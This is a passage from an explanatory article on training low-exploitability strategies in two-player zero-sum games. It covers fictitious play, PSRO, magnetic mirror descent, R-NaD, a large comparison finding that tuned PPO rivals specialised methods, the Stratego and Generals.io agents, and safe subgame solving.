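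With a fixed step size, the path is also unpredictable. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that multiplicative weights is chaotic in zero-sum games. Two training runs that start with almost identical accumulated payoffs separate exponentially fast, and a tiny difference doubles within a time proportional to 1/η². The result also covers players who use different methods from the same family and step sizes that decrease slowly. Earlier work, which they summarise, had shown that the strategies always move away from an interior equilibrium, as in the table above.

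### The average and the latest strategy

Averaged over the starting strategy and the first thirteen updates in the example, the learner plays Rock 26% of the time, Paper 32% and Scissors 41%. This average strategy has an exploitability of only 0.09, while the fourteen individual strategies range from 0.28 to 0.80. Cheung and Piliouras compare this to two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes. The average would poorly describe how they govern at any given time.

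A programmer can choose to use the average strategy, as CFR does. Averaging is easy when the strategy is a table. It is harder with neural networks because averaging the weights of a network that always plays Rock and one that always plays Paper doesn't produce a network that plays each half the time. Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR therefore need extra networks. Perolat and colleagues give this difficulty as a main reason to look for methods whose latest strategy converges.

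### What neural networks add

Some reinforcement-learning methods learn only the value of each action and then choose the action with the highest value, which makes the player deterministic. In rock-paper-scissors, every deterministic strategy loses every game to its best response, so better value estimates can't make such a player less exploitable.

Methods that learn probabilities directly, called policy-gradient methods, can represent a mixed strategy but may not keep it mixed. In a standard model of such learning, called replicator dynamics, an action's probability changes at a rate equal to:

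*probability* × (*value of the action* − *average value*)

After thirteen updates in the table above, Paper is a good action again, but its probability is only 0.008, so it recovers about forty times more slowly than it would from one-third. A learner that learns from sampled games would also try Paper only about once in 120 games, so it would have little data on how good Paper has become.

A network can also forget how to beat opponents it no longer meets. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which each player chooses a number and one player pays the other the product of the two. Each player's best response depends on the sign of the other's number. Whenever one number changes sign, the other player has to relearn its response, and the two learners circle around zero. The paper suggests training a network that takes the other player's strategy as input and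 returns a response, so it can retain its answers to strategies not currently in use.

Noise makes all of this worse. Suppose the learner with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 estimates its values from a single game, in which it plays Paper and beats Rock. To correct for playing Paper only a fifth of the time, it multiplies the payoff by an importance weight of 5. With η = 1, it then multiplies the probability of Paper by exp(5), or about 148, before renormalizing, so one lucky game raises that probability from 20% to 97%. Smaller steps, larger batches of games and baselines all reduce this effect, but they require more computation or a more complex algorithm.

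### Fictitious play

One remedy is to train against past opponents as well as the current one. Programs for the video games StarCraft and Dota did this by playing earlier versions of themselves. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that such measures help, but object that they lack a theoretical foundation, are hard to tune and do not transfer easily to new games.

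Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is a version of self-play in which the exploitability of the players' average strategies approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. In each round, every player computes a best response to the average of the opponent's strategies in all previous rounds and adds it to their own average. To play this average, a player can pick one round's strategy at random for each game, as Single Deep CFR does.

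Convergence can be slow. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors starts with Rock, plays against a copy of itself, and keeps its current action whenever two actions are equally good. It then plays Rock once, Paper 3 times, Scissors 6 times, Rock 9 times, and so on. The exploitability of its average strategy falls to 0.1 after 60 rounds but to 0.01 only after 6,600, so ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many rounds. If the player instead switched actions on ties, it would reach 0.01 within 100 rounds. When a neural network computes the best responses, small errors in its estimates determine how such ties are broken.

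Each round is also expensive. In a large game, finding a best response is a complete reinforcement-learning problem, and thousands of rounds would mean thousands of training runs. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, avoids this by updating everything at once. Each player has two networks:

- The first learns by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible against the opponent's current behaviour.
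- The second learns to imitate the actions that the first has chosen over the whole of training, so it approximates the average strategy.

In NFSP, each player uses its average-strategy network in most games and its best-response network in the rest, so each best-response network trains mainly against the opponent's average strategy. This takes a lot of memory because the average-strategy network needs a representative record of all past best responses. Perolat and colleagues note that NFSP kept two datasets, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

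### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every past best response the same weight, even the poor ones from the start of training. Double oracle chooses the weights more carefully:

1. It starts with a small collection of strategies for each player.
2. It calculates the payoff for every pairing of the collected strategies.
3. It finds an equilibrium of the "metagame", in which each player may only choose a strategy from the collection.
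4. It computes a best response to each player's equilibrium mixture, adds the results to the collection, and returns to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with Rock, the algorithm adds Paper in the first round and Scissors in the second. The metagame then includes every strategy, so its equilibrium is also the equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm can stop when a best response gains nothing against the metagame's equilibrium mixture, because that mixture is then an equilibrium of the full game.

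Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies this to large games. It trains each best response with reinforcement learning and estimates the payoffs by playing the collected networks against each other. With *n* networks for each player, it has *n*² pairings to estimate. The finished player is again a mixture, which selects one network before each game.

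Double oracle can still take many rounds. Suppose two players secretly choose whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the player with the higher number wins 1 divided by the difference. The best response to 1 is 2, which wins a payoff of 1, and the best response to 2 is 3. Starting from 1, double oracle adds one number per round and needs 99 best responses to reach 100, the equilibrium strategy. Each new strategy beats all the earlier ones, but exploitability stays at 1 until the last round. Rudolph and colleagues, citing a 2024 analysis by Zhang and Sandholm, point out that both fictitious play and double oracle can converge slowly. They are not convinced that the many neural versions of these methods have solved the problem.

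### Magnetic mirror descent

Another remedy changes the learning rule so that the latest strategy itself converges. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, introduced magnetic mirror descent, which pulls the learner toward a reference strategy called the magnet. At each update, the learner chooses the strategy π that maximises:

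sum over *a* of π(*a*) × *q*(*a*) − α × KL(π, magnet) − (1/η) × KL(π, old)

The first term is the expected payoff. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one strategy is from another:

KL(π, ρ) = sum over *a* of π(*a*) × ln[π(*a*) / ρ(*a*)]

It is zero when the two strategies are the same. The number α sets the strength of the pull toward the magnet, and the last term keeps the new strategy close to the old one.

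At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(*a*) must therefore be the same for every action:

*q*(*a*) − α ln[π(*a*) / magnet(*a*)] − (1/η) ln[π(*a*) / old(*a*)] = constant

Multiplying by η and collecting the terms in ln π(*a*) gives:

(1 + αη) ln π(*a*) = ln old(*a*) + αη ln magnet(*a*) + η*q*(*a*) + constant

Dividing by 1 + αη and taking exponentials turns this into the update rule, in which the constant only rescales the probabilities:

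new(*a*) ∝ [old(*a*) × magnet(*a*)^(αη) × exp(η*q*(*a*))]^(1/(1 + αη))

With α = 0, this is multiplicative weights. With α = 1, η = 1 and a magnet that plays every action a third of the time, the calculation for the earlier starting point is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value *q* | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Old × 1/3 × exp(*q*) | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.045 |
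| Square root | 0.447 | 0.315 | 0.211 |
| New probability | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The new strategy's exploitability is 0.24, compared with 0.40 before the update and 0.45 after the same update without a magnet. It falls to 0.03 after five updates and 0.003 after nine. This example makes the method look better than it is, because the magnet happens to be the equilibrium.

Sokota and colleagues proved that convergence doesn't depend on this coincidence. With a fixed magnet, the strategies approach an equilibrium of the game whose payoffs include the pull toward the magnet. Each update divides the KL divergence from this regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + αη, if η is at most α/*L*². In rock-paper-scissors, the largest payoff, *L*, is 1, so the example just meets the condition. The divergence must therefore at least halve with each update, and the first update reduces it from 0.145 to 0.046.

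No positive step size satisfies the condition when α is zero, and a weak pull requires small steps. The largest permitted step halves the divergence about every 70 updates with α = 0.1 and about every 6,900 with α = 0.01. These are worst-case rates, so training may be faster.

Widely used policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) have similar components. Rudolph and colleagues observe that PPO also maximises expected payoff, limits the size of each update, and usually rewards randomness, which has much the same effect as a uniform magnet. They suspect that PPO did badly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers gave it the small randomness bonus that suits single-player problems, and they tested this idea in a large comparison of training methods.

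### Why the equilibrium shifts

The pull toward a magnet usually leads the learner to a strategy that is not an equilibrium of the original game. In biased matching pennies, Heads and Tails earn the same at the equilibrium of two-thirds Heads, so a player loses nothing by moving slightly toward a 50:50 magnet and reduces the penalty by doing so. The two players therefore settle somewhere else:

| Strength α | Player 1 chooses Heads | Player 2 chooses Heads | Exploitability in the original game |
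|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.638 | 0.123 |
| 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.686 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.669 | 0.002 |

Lowering α during training reduces the distortion, but it also slows the guaranteed rate of convergence, as described above. In experiments with neural networks on Leduc poker, Perolat and colleagues got their best result by lowering α gradually to 0.05, and found that training could diverge when the final value was too low. They also suggest that a strong randomness bonus may explain some earlier reports of self-play converging without averaging.

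The designer can instead keep α fixed and move the magnet. Perolat and colleagues developed this approach, which became Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the training method of the Stratego program DeepNash. R-NaD repeats three steps:

1. It changes the payoffs. For each action a player takes, the player pays the opponent α × ln[π(*a*) / magnet(*a*)].
2. It trains the players on the changed game until their strategies settle.
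3. It makes the resulting strategies the new magnets.

The reward transfer discourages actions that the player uses more often than the magnet does. With α = 1 and a uniform magnet, a player who chooses Rock 60% of the time and Paper and Scissors 20% each loses 0.59 in reward for each Rock and gains 0.51 for each Paper or Scissors. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

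Perolat and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the method on ordinary matching pennies, where player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The first magnets choose Heads 99.9% of the time, and α is 0.2. The table gives their first-round result, followed by two more rounds calculated the same way.

| Rounds completed | Player 1 chooses Heads | Player 2 chooses Heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
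| 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.263 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.387 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.024 |

Each round ends at a distorted equilibrium, but the distortions shrink. Perolat and colleagues proved that the KL divergence from the true equilibrium falls in each round by at least the divergence between the new and old magnets. The strategies can therefore stop moving only at an equilibrium of the original game. For games with several moves, Perolat and colleagues proved convergence only when all the equilibria are interior, and conjectured that the strategies converge more generally.

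DeepNash follows the same steps with a neural network, but it moves the magnet after a fixed number of training steps, whether or not the strategies have settled, and blends gradually from one magnet to the next. The network gives every legal move some probability, so the trained strategy still made occasional blunders. The researchers removed the least likely moves in a final stage of training and filtered out remaining mistakes during play. They describe the result as an approximate equilibrium, but computing a best response is intractable in Stratego, so nobody has measured how far the strategy is from an exact equilibrium.

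### What has been proved for policy gradients

In games with several moves, the convergence theorem for magnetic mirror descent applies to strategies in sequence form, which list the probability that a player's own choices produce each possible sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the probabilities at each information set separately. Sokota and colleagues found that magnetic mirror descent also worked well when used this way, but they did not prove that it converges.

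The difference matters because a player's payoff is a linear function of the sequence probabilities. The payoff is not linear in the separate action probabilities because it contains their products, such as the probability of passing first times the probability of then calling. A learner that follows the gradient with respect to the separate probabilities could, in principle, get stuck at a poor strategy that no small change improves.

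Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can work here. Their guarantee concerns the best strategy that appears at some point in training, which need not be the last. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, then proved that the latest strategy converges to an approximate equilibrium. Their theorem covers three versions of policy gradient, including natural policy gradient, a close relative of PPO. It requires the following:

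- The game has two players with opposed interests, who never forget what they knew or did.
- The learner stores a separate parameter for every action at every information set.
- The players update in turn, and one learns faster than the other.
- The payoffs include a reward for randomness at each position that play reaches.
- Every action keeps at least a small minimum probability.
- In a small fraction of games, each player picks one of their own information sets at random and plays the actions that lead toward it.
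- Each update uses a batch of sampled games.

Kalogiannis and Farina show that, under these conditions, the gradient at a strategy can be small only if the player has little left to gain, so a learner can't get stuck at a poor strategy. One player learns much faster and stays close to a best response to the slower player, who in effect learns to do well against a worst-case opponent.

The forced exploration also addresses weaknesses that survive because play rarely reaches them. In Leduc, where each player has 468 information sets, a player who explores in 10% of games would aim for any given one at least once every 4,680 games on average. Whether play gets there also depends on the deal and the opponent's moves. The exploration and the minimum probabilities also force the player to make some bad moves, so both must be small for the result to be close to an equilibrium. The limit on training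 time grows as they shrink.

That limit is a polynomial in the required precision and several properties of the game, one of which is 2 raised to the power of the game's length. Kalogiannis and Farina justify this term by noting that a game tree usually grows exponentially with the game's length, so the limit is still polynomial in the size of the tree. For a Stratego game of 300 moves, however, 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They say their analysis is loose in places and expect others can improve it. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, which share parameters between information sets, so an update meant for one position changes the strategy at others.

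## Which training methods leave the least exploitable strategies?

The convergence proofs for policy-gradient methods don't cover neural networks, so researchers have to compare training methods by training many agents and measuring the results. Rudolph and colleagues did this to test their hypothesis that, contrary to common belief in the field, well-tuned generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO do at least as well as neural methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. Earlier papers had usually included PPO only as a baseline for a new algorithm to beat. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that those baselines were weak because researchers expected PPO to fail and had little incentive to tune it.

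### Five games with exact measurements

The comparison uses five games that are large for this kind of research but small enough to measure exploitability exactly. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making higher claims about all four dice until one challenges the other. The other four games are ordinary and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a 3×3 board. Players can't see each other's moves, so they sometimes try to use an occupied cell. When this happens, they choose another cell in the ordinary versions but lose the turn in the abrupt ones.

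| Game | Information sets (millions) | Game states (billions) | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 | 0.24 | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 19.1 | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 29.3 | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 19.9 | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 27.1 | 0.550 |

In Dark Hex, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the first player can always win, even without seeing the opponent's pieces.

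OpenSpiel's standard best-response calculation ran out of memory on all five games, on a machine with 256 GB. The tool that Rudolph and colleagues released, exp-a-spiel, took between 11 and 47 seconds on the same machine. It uses the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree. The first player's expected payoff is:

*u*₁ = sum over *s* and *t* of *x*(*s*) × *A*(*s*, *t*) × *y*(*t*)

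Here *x*(*s*) is the probability that the first player's own choices produce the sequence of actions *s*, and *y*(*t*) is the same for the second player. *A*(*s*, *t*) is the payoff where the two sequences end the game, multiplied by the probability of the deals or dice rolls that lead there. To find a best response to a fixed *y*, the tool sums *A*(*s*, *t*) × *y*(*t*) over all *t* for each *s*. It then works backwards through the first player's information sets and picks the action with the highest total at each.

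The Kuhn poker player who always folds the Queen to a bet is a small example. When the first player holds the Jack, betting wins 1 against the Queen and loses 2 against the King. Each deal has probability 1/6, so betting contributes −1/6 to the first player's expected value. If the first player passes, an opponent with the Queen also passes and wins the showdown, which contributes −1/6. An opponent with the King bets, and the first player does better to fold, which contributes another −1/6. Passing therefore totals −1/3, so the best response is to bet every Jack. The difference of 1/6 is the exploitability calculated for this player in the first section.

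The full table *A* would be too large to store for the five games, so the tool generates its entries as needed. In the board games, it also divides the work between processor threads according to the first two moves.

### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues compared three generic policy-gradient methods with four specialised ones. The generic methods were PPO, its close relative PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). The specialised methods were NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD. All seven used networks of the same size.

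For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings with three runs of each, for a total of 5,250 runs. Most settings ranged from one-eighth to eight times their default values. They then trained the five best combinations for each method and game ten more times from new random starting points, which added 1,750 runs. Without this second round, a method could have looked good because of a few lucky runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole experiment used over 345,000 hours of processor time.

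The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal to one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in some cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. PSRO did poorly in both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and in Abrupt Dark Hex, but in ordinary Dark Hex it sometimes found an exact equilibrium.

Dark Hex is an unusually favourable game for PSRO because the first player has a deterministic winning strategy. A single best response can therefore solve the game, and any strategy for the second player is then part of an equilibrium. Yet the median PSRO result for Dark Hex in the tuning runs had an exploitability of 1, which means it would lose every game to a worst-case opponent. Rudolph and colleagues also trained each of PSRO's best responses for up to 20 times as long, but this worsened the results in all four board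 games, probably because fewer best responses fit into 10 million steps.

They also selected one trained strategy per method and played these strategies against each other. The table shows MMD's average score per game, with MMD moving first in half the games.

| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
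| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

PPO and PPG scored within 0.03 of MMD in every column. NFSP was the strongest of the three opponents in four games and level with ESCHER in phantom tic-tac-toe. PSRO was the weakest in every game except Dark Hex.

### The randomness bonus

The results were also consistent with the suspicion that earlier researchers had set PPO's randomness bonus too low. This bonus is the randomness of the strategy multiplied by the entropy coefficient. Rudolph and colleagues found the lowest average exploitability with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the default for PPO in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01.

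If one action is worth 0.1 less than another, a player who maximises payoff plus bonus with a bonus coefficient of 0.1 chooses the worse action about 37% as often as the better one. With a coefficient of 0.01, that falls to about 0.005%. The larger coefficient keeps the worse action in use, so the player can return to it quickly if the opponent adapts and it becomes the better one.

### Comparison with tabular solvers

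For games of this size, tabular solvers can produce less exploitable strategies than neural methods. The table gives the exploitability of the tabular solvers in the same software after 512 iterations.

| Game | Discounted CFR | Ordinary CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000002 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.0010 | 0.030 | 0.19 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0004 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
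| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0004 | 0.016 | 0.29 |

When Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of MMD against previously published results, they estimated its exploitability at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Discounted CFR was therefore a few hundred times less exploitable than MMD. Tabular fictitious play was no better than neural MMD in Abrupt Dark Hex.

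The solvers had far more information, since every iteration covers the whole game. A neural run makes 10 million decisions, so it can visit at most 37% of the information sets in Abrupt Dark Hex and must generalise to the rest. A modern version of CFR is clearly the better choice when the whole game fits in memory, but the policy-gradient hypothesis is about games that are too large for that.

### Limits of the comparison

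Rudolph and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis but don't establish it. Four of their five games are similar to one another. They tested one method from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Preliminary experiments also suggested that every method would keep improving beyond 10 million steps, so longer training might change the ranking.

The tuning may have favoured the generic methods too. The search for their entropy coefficient started from a value that had already worked for MMD in two of the five games, while the search for NFSP's settings started from those for Leduc poker. One of the researchers, Samuel Sokota, was also the lead author of the paper that introduced MMD, although another, Gabriele Farina, had helped develop ESCHER. Rudolph and colleagues invite scrutiny of their tuning for this reason and published the results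 of every run.

### Evidence from other experiments

Results differ in smaller games. Reddi and colleagues trained PPO and PQN, a method that learns action values, on Kuhn and Leduc poker for 10 million samples each. Both methods tended to oscillate. Combining either one with NFSP, which trains a second network to learn the average strategy, lowered exploitability in both games, but the results in Leduc were still far from an equilibrium. Deep CFR nearly solved Kuhn poker but also did poorly in Leduc.

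This doesn't directly contradict the larger comparison. Success in Leduc depends on very precise probabilities, which an average strategy may provide more easily than the latest strategy. An entropy bonus that is too small could also cause oscillation. Reddi and colleagues ran these experiments to validate their software and provide baselines, not to find the best settings for each method. Testing PPO in Leduc over a wide range of entropy coefficients would help separate the two explanations.

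In two-player Texas hold'em, the NFSP-based agents usually lost to a version of ReBeL trained on half as many samples. ReBeL has a large advantage because it uses CFR to search during play and has access to the rules of the game. This test did not include plain PPO.

The specialised methods may also have room to improve. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a system called AlphaEvolve to search for better versions of CFR and PSRO. A language model repeatedly rewrote parts of the algorithm's code, and the system favoured the versions with the lowest exploitability on four small training games. The best version of CFR was less exploitable than seven human-designed versions on 15 of 18 games, including the four training games.

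Li and colleagues then removed the algorithm's components one at a time. The most important was a rule that excludes the first 500 of 1,000 iterations from the average strategy, so that poor early play doesn't affect it. Without this rule, exploitability on the 14 other games typically rose about a hundredfold. Another component quickly shrinks accumulated negative regrets by multiplying them by a factor that falls from 1/2 to about 1/3 over the 1,000 iterations. A standard setting of discounted CFR keeps this factor at 1/2.

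Several other components helped mainly on the four training games. A simplified algorithm without them was typically about six times more exploitable than the original on those games, but 24% less exploitable on the other games. The search had partly fitted the algorithm to the training games, a risk for any method tuned on a few benchmarks. The 500-iteration rule may depend on stopping after 1,000 iterations.

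These results don't show how neural versions of CFR or PSRO would compare with PPO. Li and colleagues used tables for CFR and gave PSRO exact best responses, which avoids its most computationally demanding step in large games. Every game had fewer than 350,000 information sets, and the results come from a single run of the search. Some of the games have three or more players, and in those games low exploitability doesn't guarantee good results against every opponent.

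### Stratego

In much larger games such as Stratego, which has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, researchers rely on match results. DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues trained with R-NaD in 2022, won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website and reached the top three of the site's all-time rankings, though the best human players remained stronger.

In November 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced Ataraxos, which they described as vastly superhuman, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

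Ataraxos trains one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both learn through self-play with policy gradients. The moving network's training uses the same two penalties as MMD, with a fixed random strategy as the magnet. Training starts with large updates and a strong pull toward randomness, and gradually reduces both. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly left the program weak.

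Training took a week on 16 H100 GPUs and covered 163 million finished games. A third network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces for search during play, took another four days on four GPUs. Training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main training run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's and used 1/30 as many games. That run still took about 20,000 times as many steps as each run in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues.

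Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took place over three weeks so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he received an extra $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. The same approach also produced strong programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi and the three-player game *dou dizhu*, neither of which is a two-player zero-sum game.

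### Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They move at the same time and see only the area around their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tested whether PPO could master the game by playing only against its current self, without a collection of past opponents.

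The agent's only rewards were 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a bonus for randomness. An untrained agent playing at random almost never finds a distant base, so training started with the two bases close together and gradually moved them apart. Like Ataraxos, the agent learned only from moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, in this case the 25% with the largest difference, which halved the time per training iteration. The final run took seven days on four graphics processors.

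For actual play, Straka and colleagues used a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand iterations. Averaging weights can work here because networks from nearby iterations are similar. The averaged network beat the latest one for most of training, by a margin equivalent to winning about 59% of games on average and 55% near the end. They suggest that it retains ways of handling opponents that the latest network no longer faces. They measured this benefit in matches, so the effect of averaging on exploitability is unknown.

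The agent played on the game's public ladder for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Its record was 189–67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and 32–18 against shimatetsu, the other top-rated human.

### Why these records do not show low exploitability

Match results can give only a lower bound on exploitability. The leading human players lost overall to both Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent, so these matches neither show a weakness in either program nor rule one out.

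In the smaller games, a strategy can beat those trained by other methods by a wide margin and still be exploitable. In phantom tic-tac-toe, MMD scored 0.30 per game against NFSP and 0.40 against PSRO, but Rudolph and colleagues estimated that a worst-case opponent would win about 0.14 per game from a strategy trained with MMD.

Niemeijer's series is better evidence than the ladder results, because he was preparing for one fixed opponent and had a reason to look for its faults. But twenty games gave him few chances to find them. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning could play millions of games against the same strategy and try plans that no human would consider.

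A total score can also hide a weakness that an opponent discovers late. The 189–67 record would be the same if Mithraaaa had lost 189 of the first 236 games and then found a plan that won the last 20.

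## Does searching during play make a strategy safer?

A trained network has to cover every position in the game, but a single match reaches only a few. Subgame solving uses time during play to improve the strategy for the current position. The program starts from a blueprint, the strategy computed before play. At a decision, it treats the rest of the game as a smaller game, solves it, and plays the solution instead of the blueprint. In poker, this subgame includes every pair of hands consistent with the public cards and the bets so far.

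Searching during play makes chess programs stronger, but in games with hidden information it can leave a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint, because the best play there depends on what the opponent has done so far.

### Fixing a belief about the past

The simplest method, called unsafe or Bayesian subgame solving, assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) shows with rock-paper-scissors that this method can make an equilibrium blueprint exploitable. Player 1 secretly picks each action a third of the time, and player 2 then responds. If the solver takes player 1's probabilities as fixed, every response earns zero on average, so "always Rock" is a correct solution to the subgame, even though it loses every game to an opponent who switches to Paper.

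The same thing happens in larger games. Burch and colleagues started with a Leduc poker strategy that was exploitable for less than a billionth of a chip per hand. They kept its first betting round and replaced the second by solving it again during play. With unsafe solving, exploitability settled at about 0.08 chips per hand, and more computation did not reduce it.

### The resolving gadget

Burch and colleagues solved this problem by adding a decision for the opponent at the start of the subgame. This addition is the resolving gadget. If player 1 is the one searching, the method has five steps:

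1. For each private state player 2 could be in, such as each possible hand, calculate the most that player 2 could earn from there against the blueprint.
2. Start a new game by drawing the hidden state at random. The probabilities include the deal and player 1's own earlier actions, but leave out player 2's.
3. Let player 2, who knows their own private state, either take the payoff from step 1 and end the game, or enter the subgame.
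4. If player 2 enters, continue under the normal rules.
5. Solve this game, and use player 1's part of the solution in the real one.

Suppose player 1's blueprint in biased matching pennies chooses Heads half the time. Matching Heads pays 1 and matching Tails pays 2, so the blueprint earns an average of 1/2 if player 2 chose Heads and 1 if player 2 chose Tails. These are the fixed payoffs. Player 2's best response is Heads, and the game's value is 2/3, so the blueprint's exploitability is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

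In the gadget game, let *x* be the new probability that player 1 chooses Heads. If player 2 enters, player 1 earns *x* after Heads and 2(1 − *x*) after Tails. Player 2 enters whenever entering gives player 1 less than the fixed payoff.

| *x* | Player 1 earns after Heads | Player 1 earns after Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (player 2 enters) | 1 (fixed payoff) | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 (either) | 1 (either) | 3/4 |
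| 2/3 | 1/2 (fixed payoff) | 2/3 (player 2 enters) | 7/12 |
| 1 | 1/2 (fixed payoff) | 0 (player 2 enters) | 1/4 |

Player 1 does best with *x* = 1/2, the blueprint strategy. Always choosing Heads, which unsafe solving might recommend, is now the worst option in the table.

Burch and colleagues proved that this protection is general. If player 1 follows an equilibrium of the gadget game inside the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else, then:

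exploitability of the refined strategy ≤ exploitability of the blueprint

In the proof, player 2 can't average more than the fixed payoffs because player 1 can always fall back on the blueprint, and can't average less because player 2 can always take those payoffs. At equilibrium, player 2 therefore gains nothing by entering the subgame in any private state, and can't make reaching it more profitable than before by changing plans earlier in the game.

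The inequality assumes exact payoffs and an exact solution. If these are approximate, exploitability can rise by an amount that depends on the error in each and on the number of private states at the start of the subgame. In the Leduc experiment, the gadget's exploitability kept falling toward zero as the solver ran longer. Burch and colleagues also tried a poor Leduc blueprint that treated some different cards as identical and was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. The gadget reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving resulted in 0.39.

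### Getting more than the guarantee

In the penny game, the gadget returned a blueprint that still loses 1/6 per game to its worst opponent. The equilibrium strategy, *x* = 2/3, would raise player 1's earnings after Heads from 1/2 to 2/3 but lower them after Tails from 1 to 2/3. The gadget doesn't allow any reduction after Tails, even though a sensible opponent would never choose Tails against this blueprint.

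Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, developed two ways around this. One uses the opponent's earlier mistakes. Player 2 loses an extra 1/2 by choosing Tails against the blueprint, which they call a gift. Player 1 can safely return the gift, so the fixed payoff after Tails can drop from 1 to 1/2. Any *x* between 1/2 and 3/4 then satisfies the gadget. An existing variant, the max-margin gadget, maximizes the smallest improvement over the fixed payoffs. Combined with the gift, it gives *x* = 2/3, the equilibrium.

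The other way is to replace the fixed payoffs with estimates of what each private state would be worth if both players played well throughout. In the penny game, the correct estimate is 2/3 after either choice, which makes *x* = 2/3 the only solution. Using estimates gives up the guarantee relative to the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm proved a different one for the max-margin gadget in games where all actions are public. The resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that search could have found, where Δ is the largest error in the estimates.

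A poor blueprint can still provide good value estimates. Brown and Sandholm solved a simplified version of a poker game that was 0.02% the size of the full game. The second player could win up to 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the resulting first-player strategy, compared with 37 against perfect play. Yet the second player's expected winnings in the simplified game were 35, close to the true value of 37.

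All these methods were measured in shortened forms of no-limit hold'em. The table shows exploitability, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, in a game that ends after the second betting round. The blueprints grouped similar hands, and those with more groups were better.

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, no search | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
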